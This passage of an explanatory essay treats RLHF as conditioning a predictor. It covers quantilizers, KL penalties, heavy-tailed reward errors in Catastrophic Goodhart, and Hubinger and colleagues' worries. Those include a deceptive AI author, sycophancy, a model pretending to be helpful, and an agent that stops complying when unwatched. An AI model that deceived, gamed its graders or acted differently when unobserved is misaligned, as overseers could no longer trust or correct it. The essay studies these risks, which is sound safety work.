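A quantilizer is a filter whose threshold is set so that Z equals a chosen percentage. In the toy world at β = 1, tilting makes D 5.86 times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.293. A quantilizer with the same cap gives D the same probability but gives all the rest to C. Its average reward is 2.29, compared with 1.76 for the tilted distribution, and its KL from the reference model is 1.61, compared with 0.53. For someone who fears an unknown rare disaster, the cap matters most, and the tilted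 distribution is inefficient because it has a lower average reward under the same cap.

*When to use quantilization* explains why a human base distribution γ might be a sensible choice. A teacher who writes a reward function may forget some failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make. The forgotten failures should therefore be rare under γ, and making them ten times as likely may still be tolerable.

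Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the factors multiply as they do across responses. They also do badly if ordinary actions under γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility, because the expected cost of γ is then already large and the guarantee allows ten times as much.

Even a good human example may not make a good γ, because a language model only predicts what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint becomes unreliable for controlling an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. They say 2024 systems were too weak to show this failure precisely, but they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result could matter in practice.

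The bound on tilting shows how much a small prediction error can grow. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but a predictor that can't rule it out gives it a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, tilting the predictor could raise that to 2.2%, while tilting the distribution of the person's actual behaviour would leave it at zero. Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative that replaces the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

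### Who would write such a good answer

Conditioning on a high score also changes what a predictor should infer about the author. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a predictor conditioned on a complete solution to AI alignment might infer that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers. The predictor could then write what it predicts such an AI would write. This could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't very capable itself and its training data contained no examples of such an AI.

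The strength of the condition matters. Suppose one text in a thousand comes from an author who studies the grader and writes to please it, and 90% of those texts pass. If half of all other texts pass, this author accounts for only 0.2% of what passes. If only one in a thousand of the others pass, the share rises to 47%, and nearly half the output comes from the source a developer would least want. The author's texts are then 474 times as common as before, which is below the limit of 1/Z, here 527.

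The problem can arise without superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for images people find beautiful could amount to conditioning on a sycophant who wants the rater's approval.

They reply that developers could try to make that kind of author less likely by training only on data from before AI became widespread, removing AI-written text, or conditioning on an event that would have slowed AI progress, such as a disaster that destroyed chip factories. But a powerful enough AI that already existed could fake any of these observations. The predictor might give such an AI a one-in-a-million chance of existing and expect it to fake the condition. If the condition would otherwise also have a one-in-a-million chance, conditioning on it raises the probability that the AI exists to about one half.

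Hubinger and colleagues therefore also suggest asking for less ambitious work. They don't expect conditioning to be safe for work beyond any conceivable group of humans, since asking for such work practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author. Limiting requests in this way gives up the tasks for which people most want advanced AI. For ordinary requests the approach is sound, because conditioning hardly changes who the author is likely to be when half of the other texts meet the condition.

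### Rewards with heavy tails

Learned rewards need not lie between 0 and 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL penalty can fail without such a limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* defines the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper's first theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, some other distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε, however large M is and however small the KL budget ε > 0 is.

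The proof constructs it. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t for some constant c, and scale down the rest. The rewards above t then add at least about c to the average. The KL is at most about

(c/t) log[1/P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore drives the cost towards zero but not the gain.

For example, if the probability that the reward exceeds t is 1/t³, raising the total probability of rewards above 10,000 to 0.001 increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would increase the average by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10.

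If V is light-tailed, a KL close to zero also keeps V's average close to its average under the reference model. The measured reward can therefore rise sharply with no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text.

When U has a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and there is no tilted posterior for the model to match. Conditioning on a reward of at least t still makes sense, but Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V returns to its value before conditioning as t grows.

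Suppose that half of all texts are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and that the measured reward is V plus an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1. Among texts with a measured reward of at least 2, 89% are good. The share falls to 58% at a threshold of 10 and 51% at 100, because extreme measured rewards nearly always come from extreme errors, which good and bad texts are equally likely to have.

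Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama-7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for such a large divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

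Texts of limited length always have a highest reward, so the tilted distribution exists for real models. But if that maximum is in the thousands, the cap it places on amplification is too high to be useful at ordinary values of β. Restricting the reward to a narrow range restores a useful cap but can misstate the goal. For instance, if a stock-trading agent's profits are clipped, all losses beyond the clipping point receive the same reward.

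Light tails aren't enough either if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward is exact except for texts with V between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from those mediocre texts. As the score threshold rises, the average of V approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues say 0) instead of growing without limit. They suspect that such dependence explains why true reward fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, despite the light tails they found. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works.

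### A filter that lets errors through

Even with bounded rewards and perfect training, the filter's errors remain. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 0.5% of incorrect ones. If the reference model writes correct programs 10% of the time, 4% of the accepted programs are wrong, but this rises to 83% if it writes them only 0.1% of the time.

Better tests would help, but developers can condition only on what they observe, and some facts they care about can't be observed directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a diamond guarded by a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, so conditioning on a picture of the diamond doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

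One reply is that a second test often removes most of the errors. If the second test also accepts 0.5% of incorrect programs, independently of the first, the share of wrong programs among those accepted falls from 83% to about 2%. The improvement is much smaller if both tests miss the same bugs.

Writing the target down separately also lets developers sample from it before training and check whether it captures what they want, as Korbak and Perez point out. This is a good way to find common faults that readers recognise at once, such as misspelled curses, but it would not reveal a false proof that readers also accept.

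### One policy, two descriptions

Nothing so far shows that a model which matched the target would be a predictor. The penalised objective has a single optimal policy. We can describe that policy as an agent that values reward and is penalised for unusual behaviour, or as a predictor that has learned that O = 1. Both descriptions give every text the same probability, so no sample of text could be evidence for one over the other.

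Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that calling the procedure reinforcement learning is "just a redescription" of divergence minimisation. The algebra works equally well in the other direction, since the logarithm of any positive likelihood can serve as a reward. In the forum discussion, one commenter attributed the disagreement to a philosophical question about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Another noted that a decision-maker seems more natural for systems that use a search engine or talk to people. These views about what to build don't establish what training produces.

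Whether a network is an agent or a predictor matters for safety because training covers only some prompts. If the two had matching output distributions on every prompt, they would cause harm equally often. But they could behave identically on all the training prompts and differ on a prompt that makes clear nobody will grade the answer. A predictor would still write what its learned condition makes likely, while an agent that had complied only to earn reward might stop complying.

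Even a genuine predictor could have learned any of several conditions. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The two could look alike throughout training.

Tuning could turn a predictor into an agent in two ways. First, predicting people requires some machinery for planning, and training might keep that machinery while discarding the rest of the predictor. Second, a complicated condition might take up more space in the weights than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward, so training might favor the goal. This second problem doesn't arise with a prompt, which supplies the condition as input so that the weights don't have to store it.

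Proponents of the conditioned-predictor view reply that tuning starts from a predictor, and that mixing in ordinary pretraining or adding a KL penalty should force the network to keep predicting well. That would preserve its ability to predict, but a penalty on outputs can't rule out that the network also uses this ability to pursue some other goal.

### Evidence that could separate them

Hubinger and colleagues propose asking models questions that might reveal goals of their own, such as what a model would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money, or whether it would give an unhelpful answer now to be more helpful later. If tuning makes the answers much more agent-like, that is some evidence against the conditioning hypothesis.

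However, a predictor conditioned on text by an ambitious person would give similar answers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest comparing models with people. A model that is far more agent-like than humans is probably not just predicting a human, though it might be predicting an unusually driven character. Reassuring answers are weaker evidence, because a deceptive agent could give them too. The questions also have to be new to the model, since developers could train it to give whatever answers they like.

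The conditioning view also implies numerical predictions. Suppose the pretraining data labels each text with its source, and one website accounts for 2% of the reference model's texts but 10% of those that pass a filter. A model conditioned on passing should predict that website's label 10% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists the effect of RLHF on such labels as an open question. Similar tests could measure how often a tuned model attributes its own text to an AI, which is relevant to the worry about authorship. A percentage that differed from the prediction would be evidence against conditioning, but a match would not rule out an agent with the same outputs.

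Recent work on reasoning models, such as the token substitutions by Zhang and colleagues, has begun to locate what tuning changes. Their result shows where the base and trained models differ, but not whether the trained model is an agent or a conditioned predictor, because either could make those substitutions.

Looking inside the network could be more informative. An experimenter might find where the network represents what the grader will reward, then alter that representation on prompts where grading doesn't affect which text is likely. If the output changed to match the altered representation, that would be evidence of an agent seeking reward. If the output didn't change, that would lend some support to the predictor account, provided the experimenter had found the right representation. Hubinger and colleagues hope that such tools could also detect early signs of deception, such as long-term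 goals or awareness of its own situation, before a model learns to hide them.
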